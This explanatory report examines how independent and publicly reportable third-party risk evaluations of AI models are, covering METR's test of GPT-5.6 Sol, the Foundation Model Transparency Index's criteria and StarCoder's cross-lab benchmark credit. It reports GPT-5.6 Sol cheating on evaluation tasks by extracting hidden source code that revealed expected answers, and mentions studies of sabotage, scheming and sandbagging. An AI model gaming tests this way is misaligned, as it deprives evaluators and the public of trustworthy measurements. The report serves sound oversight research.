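# Third-party evaluation of AI model risks: what makes it independent and publicly reportable

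## What is a third-party evaluation of an AI model's risks?

A third-party evaluation of an AI model's risks is a test or structured study of whether the model could cause harm, carried out by people outside the organisation that built it. The harm may come from misuse (such as a criminal using the model to plan a cyberattack), from error, or from the model's own conduct, such as deceiving the people who supervise it. Outsiders have run such tests on unreleased models since at least 2023, when they tested OpenAI's GPT-4, and developers increasingly cite the results as evidence about how dangerous their models are.

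Outside evaluators matter because the developer has a stake in the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company competing on capability and speed must also decide when its own system is too risky to release, and that its safety staff can come under pressure to sign off early. Yet outsiders need the developer's permission to test a model before release or with more access than customers get. As *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes, the leading companies therefore largely control the subject of the test, the choice of tester, the payment and the release of results.

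### Basic terms

The developer is the company or project that builds a model and decides on its release. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, describes the main forms of risk evaluation. Automated evaluations are the quickest. Software puts a set of questions to the model, and a second model grades the answers against rubrics that experts wrote. Agent tests give the model tools and a longer task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists probe the model's abilities and safeguards by hand. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. The institute estimated that an automated round takes one to two weeks, including reporting, and that the most thorough kind of evaluation takes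 several weeks. It also thought the science was too new for any of these evaluations to certify a system as safe.

When developers release a new model, they publish a system card describing its risks, its safeguards, and the tests run by the developer and often by outsiders. OpenAI describes its card for the GPT-5.6 models as a report of its work to "understand and mitigate" their safety risks before deployment. In a risk report, the developer argues how dangerous its models and practices are, and outsiders may review the argument. For example, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development (METR, 2026). For Anthropic's separate Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) worked from an unredacted copy, while the public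 version had passages removed.

In this report, a third party is an evaluator significantly or fully independent of the model's developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, describes a spectrum on which first-party evaluation is done in-house, second-party evaluation is done by contractors, and third-party evaluation is independent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the same scheme and says third parties should be free of "commercial and contractual entanglement" with developers. Companies use the term more loosely. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls every outside assessor a third party, although all of them sign non-disclosure agreements and OpenAI offers all of them compensation, which some decline. Under the California report's definition, much of that work would be second-party. How much independence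 is enough remains in dispute, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a periodic scoring of developers' disclosures led by Stanford researchers, applies its own test.

### Who the evaluators are

Governments run some of the best-equipped evaluators. At the UK AI Security Institute, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. One was a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The team could read the full chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) for the Anthropic models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5, so even a government institute depends on what each company agrees to show.

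METR is the most prominent nonprofit evaluator. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen METR model evaluations, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR labels twelve of them "Partnership" and the other three "No company involvement". Those three all cover Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, which anyone can download.

Commercial firms are also entering the field. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic partnered with the consultancy Accenture in 2026 to set up a full-service evaluation practice. Academics mostly test models that any customer can use. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* contains the responses of 81 models to 100 blunt requests about self-harm, violence and crime, taken from a Stanford safety leaderboard. Anyone can look up the individual answers, but the test is saturated, meaning it no longer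 distinguishes between the best models.

Rival developers are unusual evaluators because they have the necessary skill and computers but compete with the company whose model they are judging. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, which Brundage and colleagues consider a promising development.

### One evaluation from start to finish

METR's (2026) test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June, shows the usual order of events and where a developer can affect the outcome, intentionally or not.

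**Agreement.** METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement. Because OpenAI was sharing sensitive information, its communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's text before publication. METR takes no payment for such work, though it accepts model access and tokens, the units by which companies measure model use. The developer has influence before any testing begins, because it decides whom to invite and the contract determines what the evaluator may publish. Brundage and colleagues found that these contracts are typically written for each case and confidential, so readers seldom know the terms.

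**Access.** OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of the model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought through an API, a connection that software uses to send prompts and collect replies. It also supplied a set-up guide for its coding tool and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party tests before release have used an API, and calls for developers to also admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. The developer chooses which versions evaluators can use and for how long. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that evaluators in some cases get days instead of weeks, often on a single rate-limited connection shared with other testers. The AI Security Institute estimates that a few days are enough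 for automated tests but little else.

**Testing.** METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task (in hours of a skilled person's work) at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software set-up, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard method, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

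METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. When an evaluator's own measurements fail, a developer that supplies data to help make up for them gains influence over the conclusion, though less visibly than it would through a veto.

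OpenAI then reviewed METR's draft. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential material and intellectual property, not approving conclusions about risk. METR says it did not change any conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result. Legally, however, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this in a footnote and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

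METR posted the result on its own website. A second evaluator, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, also published findings on the same model. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts and correctly answered 99% of the safe ones. The best performers, which have safeguards both in the model and around it, refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts. So unfavourable findings do get published under arrangements of this kind, but it is harder to know how many don't, since readers see only the reports that appeared.

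**Citation.** In the last step, the developer writes the system card. In the contents of its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists external evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, on alignment and on how well overseers can monitor the model, and by Apollo Research, on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test). The developer decides which outside results go into the card and how much space they get. Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mention outside evaluators only in the abstract, and that developers sometimes do not name the evaluators they used, which leaves readers with no one to ask for details.

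### Three kinds of outside work

METR's test is what OpenAI calls an independent evaluation, in which an outside team uses its own methods and reaches its own conclusion. OpenAI arranged a set of these for GPT-5, covering long-running autonomous work, scheming, deception, planning laboratory experiments, and offensive cybersecurity.

In a methodology review, the developer runs the experiment and outsiders criticise it. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model it released for anyone to download and modify. OpenAI worried that a malicious user could retrain the model for biological or cyber attacks, so it did the retraining itself to estimate the worst case. Few outside organisations have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment. Over several weeks, the reviewers read the results and the detailed method and sent recommendations. OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and explained why it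 rejected the rest.

Expert probing requires less from outsiders. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, one that answers any request, however harmful. The specialists scored how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves, and OpenAI used the scores in its own assessment. All three types are called third-party assessment, but the outsider both chooses the method and draws the conclusion only in the first. The phrase "external experts" in a system card may refer to any of them.

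Brundage and colleagues use different categories, based on what the work establishes. *Evaluation* is any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation operating it. *Verification* confirms whether a specific claim is true. *Assessment* covers both. An *audit* is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. METR's attempt to estimate a time horizon was an evaluation. METR also credits OpenAI with not training against the model's chain of thought, and checking OpenAI's records to confirm this would be verification.

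A frontier AI audit, in their sense, requires deep and secure access to non-public information and covers the whole company as well as its models. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit justifies, from the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, to the highest, where the auditor can rule out material deception. They judged that auditing in the full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, although they placed METR's review of an earlier Anthropic sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest level.

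### What developers want from it

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading developers, describes three functions of outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025). Confirmation checks the developer's own work by re-running its tests, reviewing its methods or tracing its reasoning from evidence to conclusion. Robustness tests the same safety claims with other methods, including deliberate attacks on the safeguards. Supplementation brings in expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The Forum says outside assessments can "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes.

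This is a sensible description of what a developer gains, since internal teams know their systems best and few outside groups have the skill and security for the work. But it is a weak account of independence. Supplementing internal work may only improve the company's own judgement, without adding an outside one. The Forum even allows internal assessors to carry out open-ended robustness tests, provided they are "sufficiently independent" of the teams responsible for capability tests and safeguards. And none of the three functions requires anyone outside the company to read the result. The AI Security Institute, a government body, put public confidence and the preparedness of governments among the main purposes, and both depend on findings reaching people outside the company.

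### Independence and publication are separate properties

Independence concerns who chooses the question and the method and who forms the judgement, whereas publication concerns who can read the outcome. When Charnock and colleagues design an assessment, they make the evaluator's independence one of the terms of the engagement and treat disclosure as a separate choice. The options are to publish nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report.

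An evaluation can be independent without being public. If OpenAI had used its legal right to block conclusions in the GPT-5.6 Sol report that depended on confidential information, the public would not have seen them. The evaluation would still have been independent, because METR took no payment, chose its own tests and reached its own view. Evaluations that are public but not independent are more common. For example, anyone can read the in-house tests in a system card, but they were run by the company that wants to release the model.

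Many arrangements fall in between. OpenAI's embedded assessors, from four outside organisations, may publish once OpenAI has redacted confidential information, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Brundage and colleagues would have auditors give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted version. This is reasonable because details of a safeguard can help someone break it, but outsiders then cannot check the evidence and have to trust the auditor.

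## What has to be true before an outside evaluation counts?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index contains a written test for this. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, on which companies build many different products. For the first edition of the index, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, wrote 100 yes-or-no questions about what a developer discloses and scored ten companies on one flagship model each. They call each question an indicator, and each is worth one point. Indicator 56, "Third party risks evaluation", concerns outside tests of a model's risks. The scorers award the point if all of the following are true:

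- A third party has evaluated the model's risks. A third party is an entity "significantly or fully independent of the developer".
- The results are publicly available.
- The developer's own materials disclose the results or refer to them.

For short, these are the conditions of independence, publication and citation. Bommasani and colleagues do not say how much independence is "significant". In their one example of what a third-party evaluation might involve, the developer lets the outsider choose a method different from the developer's. Outsiders also have to carry out the evaluation themselves. The methodology review of gpt-oss would not qualify, because OpenAI ran that experiment and the outsiders only criticised it.

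### Why unpublished and uncited work earns nothing

The scorers give no point if a developer reports an outside evaluation but nobody publishes the results. The index measures what the public can learn about a company, and its researchers used only public information so that others could reproduce their scores. When an evaluation stays private, the public has only the developer's word for what the evaluators found, even if the work was excellent or changed the developer's decision about release.

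The reason for the citation condition is less obvious, since a report on an evaluator's website is public whether or not the developer mentions it. One argument is that people who use a model mostly read the developer's documentation, and few will search the internet for criticism of the model. The next edition of the index, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), asked whether public information amounts to transparency if even a systematic, high-effort search fails to find it. The condition also suits the researchers' method, which is to search companies' own websites and documents and leave out what others, such as journalists, have written, because the company may not have confirmed it.

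The one exception is that the scorers may accept a justification, from either the evaluator or the developer, for keeping part of an evaluation private. This is at the scorers' discretion, and the indicator does not list acceptable reasons. A developer that withholds all the results gets no credit, however good its reason.

### Four invented cases

In this invented example, a company called Northgate releases a model called N1, and four groups test it.

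After the release, a university laboratory with no ties to Northgate measures how much N1 helps people write convincing phishing emails. The laboratory publishes a paper, and Northgate links to it in the next update to N1's system card. Northgate earns the point because the evaluation meets all the conditions.

Northgate also owns a security firm, which spends a month attacking N1's safeguards and writes a frank report. Northgate publishes the full report beside the system card and cites the results. The evaluation is public, but it fails the independence requirement because Northgate owns the firm.

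Before the release, a government institute tests whether N1 could help someone make a biological weapon. Northgate names the institute in its system card and thanks it for its advice, but neither organization publishes the findings. This evaluation fails the publication requirement, although it may be the most rigorous of the four.

A nonprofit buys ordinary access to N1 and finds that the model will help a user stalk a former partner. It publishes the transcripts and its method on its website. Northgate never mentions the work, so the evaluation does not meet the citation requirement.

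Small changes to these cases would make them harder to decide. If Northgate had hired an outside consultancy instead of using its own firm, the scorers would have to decide whether a paid contractor is "significantly" independent. A paid contractor would not qualify under the California report on frontier AI, but the index has no rule on this. If the government institute published its main findings and withheld only the prompts that got past N1's safeguards, explaining that a criminal could reuse them, Northgate could earn the point. The exception for partial disclosure seems to have been written for cases like this.

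### The scores in 2023

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) produces the index with researchers at Princeton and MIT. For the first edition, according to CRFM, the team gathered what the companies had made public by 15 September 2023. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator and settled disagreements by discussion. The companies then saw their scores, and eight of the ten contested some.

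Four of the 100 indicators were about third-party evaluation of a model's capabilities, limitations, risks and mitigations. Mitigations are changes that a developer makes to the model to reduce a risk.

| Developer and model | Capabilities | Limitations | Risks | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere, Command | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI21 Labs, Jurassic-2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
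| Anthropic, Claude 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta, Llama 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hugging Face, BLOOMZ | No | Yes | No | No |
| Stability AI, Stable Diffusion 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Google, PaLM 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon, Titan Text | No | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | No | No | No | No |
| Total | 3 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

The capabilities indicator has the same three conditions as the risks indicator, so the totals of three and four are comparable. The limitations total of nine out of ten is not comparable with them, because the scorers awarded that point whenever outside testing was possible, even if nobody had done any. A developer qualified if it sold access to its model and its usage policy didn't forbid such tests. Inflection was the only company that didn't get the point, and also the only one that gave outsiders no way to send inputs to the model and read the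 outputs.

The zero for mitigations is harder to explain. This indicator also requires only that outside testing be possible. Yet Bommasani and colleagues say in their summary that no developer provides third-party assessments of how well its mitigations work, which is a stricter standard than the indicator's. One possible reason is that testing a mitigation usually means comparing the model with a version that lacks it, which customers cannot do if the developer offers only the finished model. This explanation works less well for Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI, whose models anyone could download and modify.

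A company's general openness had little to do with whether it earned the risks point. Meta had the highest total in the index, at 54 out of 100, but did not earn the point, while AI21 Labs earned it despite being among the three lowest scorers. In 2023, no developer earned points both for its own evaluation of harms and for an outsider's evaluation of risks. Only Meta and Google earned a point for rigorously evaluating unintentional harms, such as bias, and neither earned the risks point. No company earned a point for evaluating intentional harms, such as fraud or weapons design.

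### The 2024 edition

In 2024 the researchers kept the same indicators and scoring standards, but they asked companies to report on all 100 indicators instead of searching for the information themselves. Fourteen of the 19 companies or groups they approached reported, and the average score rose from 37 to 58.

At least two of the fourteen developers earned the point for third-party risk evaluation. OpenAI, which had changed almost none of its disclosures since 2023, kept the point, and the group behind the code model StarCoder earned all seven points for risks. In the rest of the risk category, fewer developers disclosed information as the questions got harder. Twelve described their model's risks and eight demonstrated them with examples, but only five had evaluated unintentional harms and four had evaluated intentional ones. Stanford CRFM (2024) also listed evaluations of mitigations among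 the areas with no real progress.

The new procedure made the citation condition easier to meet. In 2023, a developer had to have mentioned the outside evaluation in its public documents before the researchers searched them. In 2024, it could mention the evaluation for the first time in its report to the index, which Stanford then published. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators through these reports, but someone who read only a model's ordinary documentation might still not learn that an outsider had evaluated it.

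### The 2025 redesign

For the third edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, rewrote most of the questions. Only nine indicators stayed exactly the same, and 55 were completely new. The four indicators on third-party evaluation gave way to two, both about risk. The paper defines each of them in a line and leaves the full scoring rules to a separate document:

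- "Pre-deployment risk evaluation" is about whether the developer discloses which external entities evaluated the model before its release.
- "External risk evaluation" is about whether the developer discloses the parties it contracted to evaluate the model's risks.

Five of the 13 companies earned the point for external risk evaluation: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba were among the eight that did not.

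Only IBM and Writer earned the point for pre-deployment evaluation. Wan and colleagues do not name the two companies in their discussion, but they can be deduced from the other figures. The 13 companies earned 21 points on the five risk indicators. Nine were for disclosing which risks the company had considered, four for publishing its own risk evaluations at release, one for making those evaluations reproducible, and five for external risk evaluation. That leaves two points for pre-deployment evaluation. One is IBM's, since IBM earned all five risk points. The other must be Writer's, since Writer is the only other company with a point that the other four indicators cannot account for.

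This result is surprising because OpenAI and Anthropic both let outsiders test models before release, and OpenAI names some of these testers in its system cards. The scorers probably required more than the testers' names.

The new scores are also weak evidence about whether outside evaluation has become more common since 2023, because the questions and the companies changed. Cohere, which earned the risks point in 2023, declined to take part in 2025. Seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's. Companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high on average, partly because they could disclose information an outsider would not have found.

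### What the redesign lost

The 2023 indicator was about whether the public could read the results of an evaluation, whereas the 2025 definitions are about who did the evaluation. Going by the definitions, two of the four tests of N1 could now be scored differently. Northgate got no credit in 2023 for the government institute's unpublished test, but in 2025 it could meet the definition by naming the institute. The university's phishing study, the only test to earn a point in 2023, fits neither of the new indicators because the laboratory had no contract and did its work after the release. The nonprofit's study of stalking would fit neither even if Northgate cited it. The index therefore no longer gives credit for uncommissioned research on a released model, though such research often has the fewest ties to the developer.

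*FLARE-AI* and the California report define contractors as second parties, so a developer can now earn a point for naming contracted evaluators who would not count as third parties under those definitions. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how independent contracted evaluators are.

Another change in 2025 is that scorers generally award the point even when a contract forbids the developer to disclose the information, as long as the developer is clear about the obligation. This makes sense for information that belongs to a supplier, such as the energy use of rented computers. But with outside evaluations, a developer could earn the point by citing a confidentiality clause that it had asked for itself.

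The redesign brought some improvements. When a developer names its evaluators, readers can at least ask them about the findings. The pre-deployment indicator also accounts for timing. The 2023 indicator had no deadline, so an evaluation that appeared a year after release counted as much as one that could still have delayed the release. Several new indicators cover the conditions for independent research, such as whether a developer gives outside researchers free credits to use its model (five companies disclosed that they do) and whether it publishes its policy on legal action against people who test its models in good faith.

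Still, I think the index gave up more than it gained. Readers need the findings to know whether a model is dangerous, and an evaluator's name is a poor substitute if that evaluator has signed a non-disclosure agreement, as all of OpenAI's outside assessors do.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) still appeared to be the latest edition in July 2026, because its page had no "old version" notice, unlike the page for 2024. Wan and colleagues mention a 2026 edition, in which they expect new European rules to improve disclosure about training data.

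### What the 2023 criteria leave out

The 2023 indicator remains the clearer test of whether the public can read an outsider's findings, but it leaves out much of what makes an evaluation trustworthy, most obviously its quality. To earn a point for its own evaluation of harms, a developer must report rigorous measurements of several harms by the model's release, but the indicator for outside evaluations has no such requirements. A developer could earn that point by citing its model's results on SimpleSafetyTests, even though that test is saturated. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR did not consider robust, would count as much as a precise measurement.

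The evaluator's level of access makes no difference either. An evaluator who spent an afternoon with the public version of a chatbot counts the same as one who spent a month with unreleased versions and internal documents. Funding matters only if a scorer decides that it affects independence. The conditions also don't cover the developer's control over the text. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval, but under the index it counts as just as public as a report that OpenAI hadn't seen before publication.

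A developer can also choose which evaluations to cite. Suppose five outside groups evaluate a model and four find serious problems. The developer can cite only the fifth and still earn the point, because one evaluation is enough.

A developer can also make an evaluation fail the citation condition by not mentioning it, as Northgate did with the nonprofit's study. The condition makes sense for the index, which scores developers, because a developer that ignores published evidence about its own model deserves to lose a point for transparency. But Northgate's silence has no bearing on whether N1 helps stalkers, and requiring citation would let the company being evaluated decide which evaluations count. Someone who wants evidence about a model should therefore look for independence and publication, and treat citation as information about the developer.

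### The case for the criteria

The best argument for the 2023 criteria is that outsiders can check them. A reader can check publication and citation by finding the evaluator's report and a reference to it in the developer's materials. Payment, access and editorial rights are usually set out in contracts the public cannot read, so an index that scored those terms would have to rely on whatever the companies chose to reveal. Scoring the quality of an evaluation would require experts in biology, cybersecurity and every other area of risk, and they would often disagree.

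Simple criteria also make the scoring fairly consistent. Before any discussion, the two scorers for the Foundation Model Transparency Index agreed on 85.2% of scores in 2023, 85.3% in 2024 and 89.4% in 2025. These rates cover the whole index, so agreement on the third-party indicators alone may differ. The index publishes every company's score on every indicator, along with the companies' transparency reports, so anyone who doubts a score can look up the evidence for it.

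The scorers sometimes overlook relevant information. In 2025 the team had an AI agent search for information on the six companies that had not submitted reports, and compared the results with its own. The agent found relevant information that people had missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company. A zero on an indicator may therefore mean only that nobody found the information. Companies have a strong incentive to correct mistakes that lower their scores, but much less reason to point out mistakes that raise them. In 2025 scores rose by an average of 9.71 points after companies had seen the drafts and replied.

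Independence is the hardest condition to check, because a reader can't confirm that an evaluator has no undisclosed contract with the developer. To reduce this problem, the index could award the point only if the evaluator's report states who paid for the work, what access the evaluators had and whether the developer could change the text. Scorers would only have to confirm that the statement was there, without judging anyone's motives. Wan and colleagues already make a similar disclosure in their own paper, which states that one of its lead authors, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the scores were final, and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

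## Does a rival lab's benchmark table count as an outside evaluation?

The 2023 criteria require an evaluator to be independent of the developer, but they contain no rule about competitors. A rival has no reason to overrate the model it is testing, but it has a reason to make its own model look better. Tests of one developer's model that another developer carries out or reports, called cross-lab evaluations, are common because a company launching a model usually publishes a table comparing it with other companies' models. In 2024, one such evaluation helped a developer earn the index's point for third-party risk evaluation.

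The model was StarCoder, which writes computer code and is free for anyone to download. BigCode, an open research collaboration, developed it with the two companies that support the collaboration, Hugging Face and ServiceNow. Bommasani and colleagues reported that the three developers had the highest score in the 2024 index, 85 points out of 100. StarCoder's transparency report, Stanford CRFM's *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow* (2024), contains the developers' answer and the scorers' decision on each indicator.

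For the third-party risks point, the developers cited two papers. One was *Code Llama* (2023), in which Meta introduced its own code models and compared them with others on safety benchmarks. The other was a study of privacy leaks in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The scorers awarded the point without explaining why in the report, so it isn't clear which paper persuaded them.

### What Meta tested

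Meta tested its own models on three public benchmarks, along with StarCoder and two general language models, Falcon and MPT. StarCoder's developers cited the results from two of the benchmarks, TruthfulQA and ToxiGen.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions on subjects such as health, finance, law and politics, written so that people who hold a common misconception will get them wrong. Meta showed each model six sample questions with answers before the test questions. It then used graders based on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, to classify each answer as true or not and informative or not. The score is the percentage of answers that were both true and informative, so dodging a question lowers it as much as repeating a myth.

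ToxiGen measures how often a model produces hateful text. The model continues harmless and indirectly hostile sentences about 13 minority groups, and a classifier (a small model trained to sort text) labels each continuation as toxic or not. A lower percentage of toxic continuations is better.

| Model | Parameters | TruthfulQA: true and informative | ToxiGen: toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | 22.77% | 10.36% |
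| Code Llama | 7 billion | 26.19% | 22.64% |
| Code Llama | 13 billion | 33.29% | 22.45% |
| Code Llama | 34 billion | 34.64% | 17.62% |
| Code Llama – Instruct | 13 billion | 36.84% | 0.01% |
| Code Llama – Instruct | 34 billion | 47.37% | 0.00% |

The Instruct models were given extra training to follow instructions and respond safely. Among the nine models in Meta's table that lacked this training, StarCoder scored worst on TruthfulQA and best on ToxiGen. It gave a true and informative answer to 186 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, compared with 283 for the largest Code Llama model.

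A reader of the transparency report would not learn this. StarCoder's developers copied Meta's explanation of how to read the table but left out StarCoder's scores.

### What the scores say about a code model's risks

Neither benchmark involves any code. A code model might write programs with security holes, help a criminal write malware, or reproduce a password from its training data. A company deciding whether to let its programmers use StarCoder would learn little about these risks from the model's answers on health and law.

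StarCoder's low TruthfulQA score probably reflects its training data. Meta built each Code Llama model by training a general model, Llama 2, on a large amount of additional code, and the TruthfulQA score fell at every size. The 13-billion-parameter model's score, for example, fell from 41.86% to 33.29%. StarCoder was trained mostly on code from the start, so it had less exposure to facts about the world. Its low toxicity may also have a mundane explanation, such as continuing an insulting sentence with something other than ordinary prose. Meta did not investigate either result. The benchmarks would matter more for someone using StarCoder as a chat assistant, a use its developers also demonstrated.

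Meta warned in *Code Llama* that these benchmarks alone "do not provide a comprehensive understanding of the risks". It also ran three red-teaming exercises on its own models, but not on StarCoder, with 25 employees, some of them malware specialists. They found that Code Llama refused to write ransomware but would write a script to encrypt every file in a user's home directory, which is a large part of what ransomware does.

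Meta tested one rival, ChatGPT, on malicious code. It gave ChatGPT and Code Llama prompts that its red-teamers had written to elicit harmful programs. A Llama 2 model scored the responses for safety, and Meta concluded that its Instruct models were safer than ChatGPT. This test was much more relevant to the real dangers of a code model than TruthfulQA, but it is also easier to distrust because Meta wrote the prompts and supplied the grader. Meta had also trained the Instruct models partly on Llama 2's own safe responses, which a Llama 2 grader might be expected to score highly. For TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, Meta used the benchmarks' standard graders.

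Before release, StarCoder's developers had also tested for a risk specific to code by running "Asleep at the Keyboard", a benchmark that checks whether a model writes insecure programs. In this case the in-house evaluation was more relevant than the outside one.

### Did the Copilot study test StarCoder?

*CodexLeaks* (Niu, Mirza and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Codex, the OpenAI model then behind GitHub Copilot, would reveal personal information from its training data. The researchers wrote 512 prompts designed to draw out such information, for example a line of code that sets a password but breaks off before the password itself. They collected five responses to each prompt and used an automatic filter to discard those that probably did not come from the training data. They then searched GitHub, the code-hosting site that supplied much of that data, for the remaining responses and checked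 the 124 most suspicious ones by hand. They confirmed 43 leaks, including email addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth and passwords.

The researchers used StarCoder only to test their filter. They could not test it on Codex because OpenAI had not published Codex's training data, so they used three models whose training data they could at least partly see, including StarCoder. They prompted StarCoder with 120 pieces of code from its own training data and collected ten responses to each. From each response they took the ten consecutive tokens that were most predictable to the model, and the filter classified that snippet as in the training data or not. The filter flagged 78% of the snippets that were in the training data, but only 17% of all the snippets it flagged were in it.

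These percentages describe the filter. Niu and colleagues did not report how often StarCoder reveals personal information, and the 43 leaks all came from Codex. The filter flagged 67.6% of the snippets. Together with the other two percentages, this implies that about 15% of all snippets matched the training data. That is a rough estimate of how much StarCoder copied, and it may be too high, because the prompts also came from the training data and ten tokens of code are often a common phrase that many programmers use.

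A filter for recognising memorised text is useful to an attacker when a model's training data is secret, so its success on such a model would be evidence of a risk. Its success on StarCoder is not, because StarCoder's training data is public and anyone looking for passwords can search it directly.

The study also mentions StarPII, a tool that StarCoder's developers used to find and mask names, email addresses, passwords and similar details before training. Niu and colleagues called this work encouraging but warned that such tools miss some cases and raise false alarms. They did not measure how much personal information got past StarPII into StarCoder's output.

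A proper leak test would be easier to run on StarCoder than on most models. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026) builds on the Copilot study to test commercial models. Because those models' training data is secret, the researchers also had to search GitHub instead, and they treat their leak count as a lower bound. With StarCoder, they could have checked each suspected leak against the training data.

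The third-party risks point therefore depends on Meta's table, which reports a measurement of something like a risk but comes from a competitor. The study by university researchers, who had no apparent stake in StarCoder, did not measure its risks.

### Benchmarks from universities

StarCoder's developers had better outside evidence of what the model can do. The scorers justified the point for third-party capabilities evaluation by citing a test on RepoBench by a researcher at the University of California, San Diego. RepoBench measures how well a model completes code in a project spread over many files. Academics who publish a benchmark want other people to use it, but they usually have no model of their own competing on it. However, RepoBench measures usefulness, and a high score does not show whether the code is safe.

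For some other indicators, the developers cited StarCoder's results on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Those results would be poor evidence of independent testing because Hugging Face runs the leaderboard and also helped to develop StarCoder. The scorers did not need them to award the point for outside evaluation of limitations, which they gave because anyone can download StarCoder and test it.

Stanford's HELM benchmark is an academic attempt to compare language models on equal terms. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reports that developers and researchers had previously tested the average model on only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios, and that some prominent models had no scenario in common. The HELM team raised the average to 96% by running 30 models under the same conditions. It published every prompt and response, so readers can check the answers behind a score. None of the 30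 models was a commercial model of Stanford's own.

Cohere and AI21 Labs, two of the four companies that earned the third-party risks point in 2023, both used HELM. Under a separate indicator, Bommasani and colleagues credited HELM with making the two companies' trustworthiness evaluations reproducible. HELM also measures bias and toxicity, so it may have helped them earn the risks point too. A later version, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), includes both companies' models, but it mainly tests capabilities and appeared three months after the index's cut-off date.

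HELM also has conflicts of interest. The same Stanford centre produces HELM and the transparency index, and Percy Liang, HELM's first-named author, is also an author of the index. When the index's scorers gave credit for using HELM, they rewarded companies for using a colleague's benchmark. This could help companies whose models Stanford had chosen to test, though it doesn't favour one company's model over another's the way a competitor's table might.

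It also matters who runs the software. HELM is open source, so a developer can run it on its own model, but that is an in-house evaluation even though someone else wrote the questions. It is a third-party evaluation only when Stanford or another outsider does the testing. Stanford may do less of this in future, since Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* notes that the project entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026.

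### Should Meta's table have counted?

There is a good case for counting a rival lab's benchmark table as an outside evaluation. Meta was a separate organisation and chose its own method, which matches the only example of third-party evaluation that the indicator gives. Because StarCoder was free to download, Meta didn't need permission from its developers, and they had no contract that let them block or edit the results. In this respect Meta was freer than METR, which needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

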